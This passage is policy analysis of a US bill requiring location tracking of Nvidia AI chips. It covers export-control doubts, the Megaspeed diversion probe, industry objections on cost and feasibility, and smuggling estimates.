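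Lawmakers already doubt Nvidia's ability to police its own customers. After Nvidia's general counsel testified in December, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company had probably had controls suited to a video-game chipmaker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed deployed. Outsiders had to rely on Nvidia's word that the count was accurate.

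### Industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. The bill's sponsors had said from the start that the technology already existed. Bill Foster, the Democratic co-sponsor, later claimed that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do what the bill required. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. However, its new rule for foreign cloud firms makes it harder for the company to argue that tracking is impossible.

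Both sides may be right. Nvidia can evidently estimate where a cooperative customer's chips are, but "untested" is a fair description of its ability to do so when the customer wants to deceive it. This is an argument for testing the mechanisms, though the association used it to oppose the requirement.

Cost is a second objection. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) note in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that the bill could bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting duties. The sponsors can cite a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. According to Infobae, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, the centre judged timed replies the cheapest of the bill's methods, and the magazine considers them the hardest to evade. If both judgements are correct, the Secretary has little reason to accept audits alone,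 except for chips that cannot run the software. Neither judgement includes the price of an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation, which the bill does not require.

Nvidia also argued in October that the chip smuggling authorities and journalists had found was "insignificant" next to the computing power China already has. Known cases are a poor measure of the total, though, because successful smugglers avoid discovery. A study by the research group C4ADS, summarised by Tom's Hardware, traced only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs along regional smuggling routes, but it also linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. If even a tenth of those purchases reached China, they would be worth more than 30 times the traced shipments. A reliable location mechanism would help settle the argument if someone other than Nvidia had checked it.
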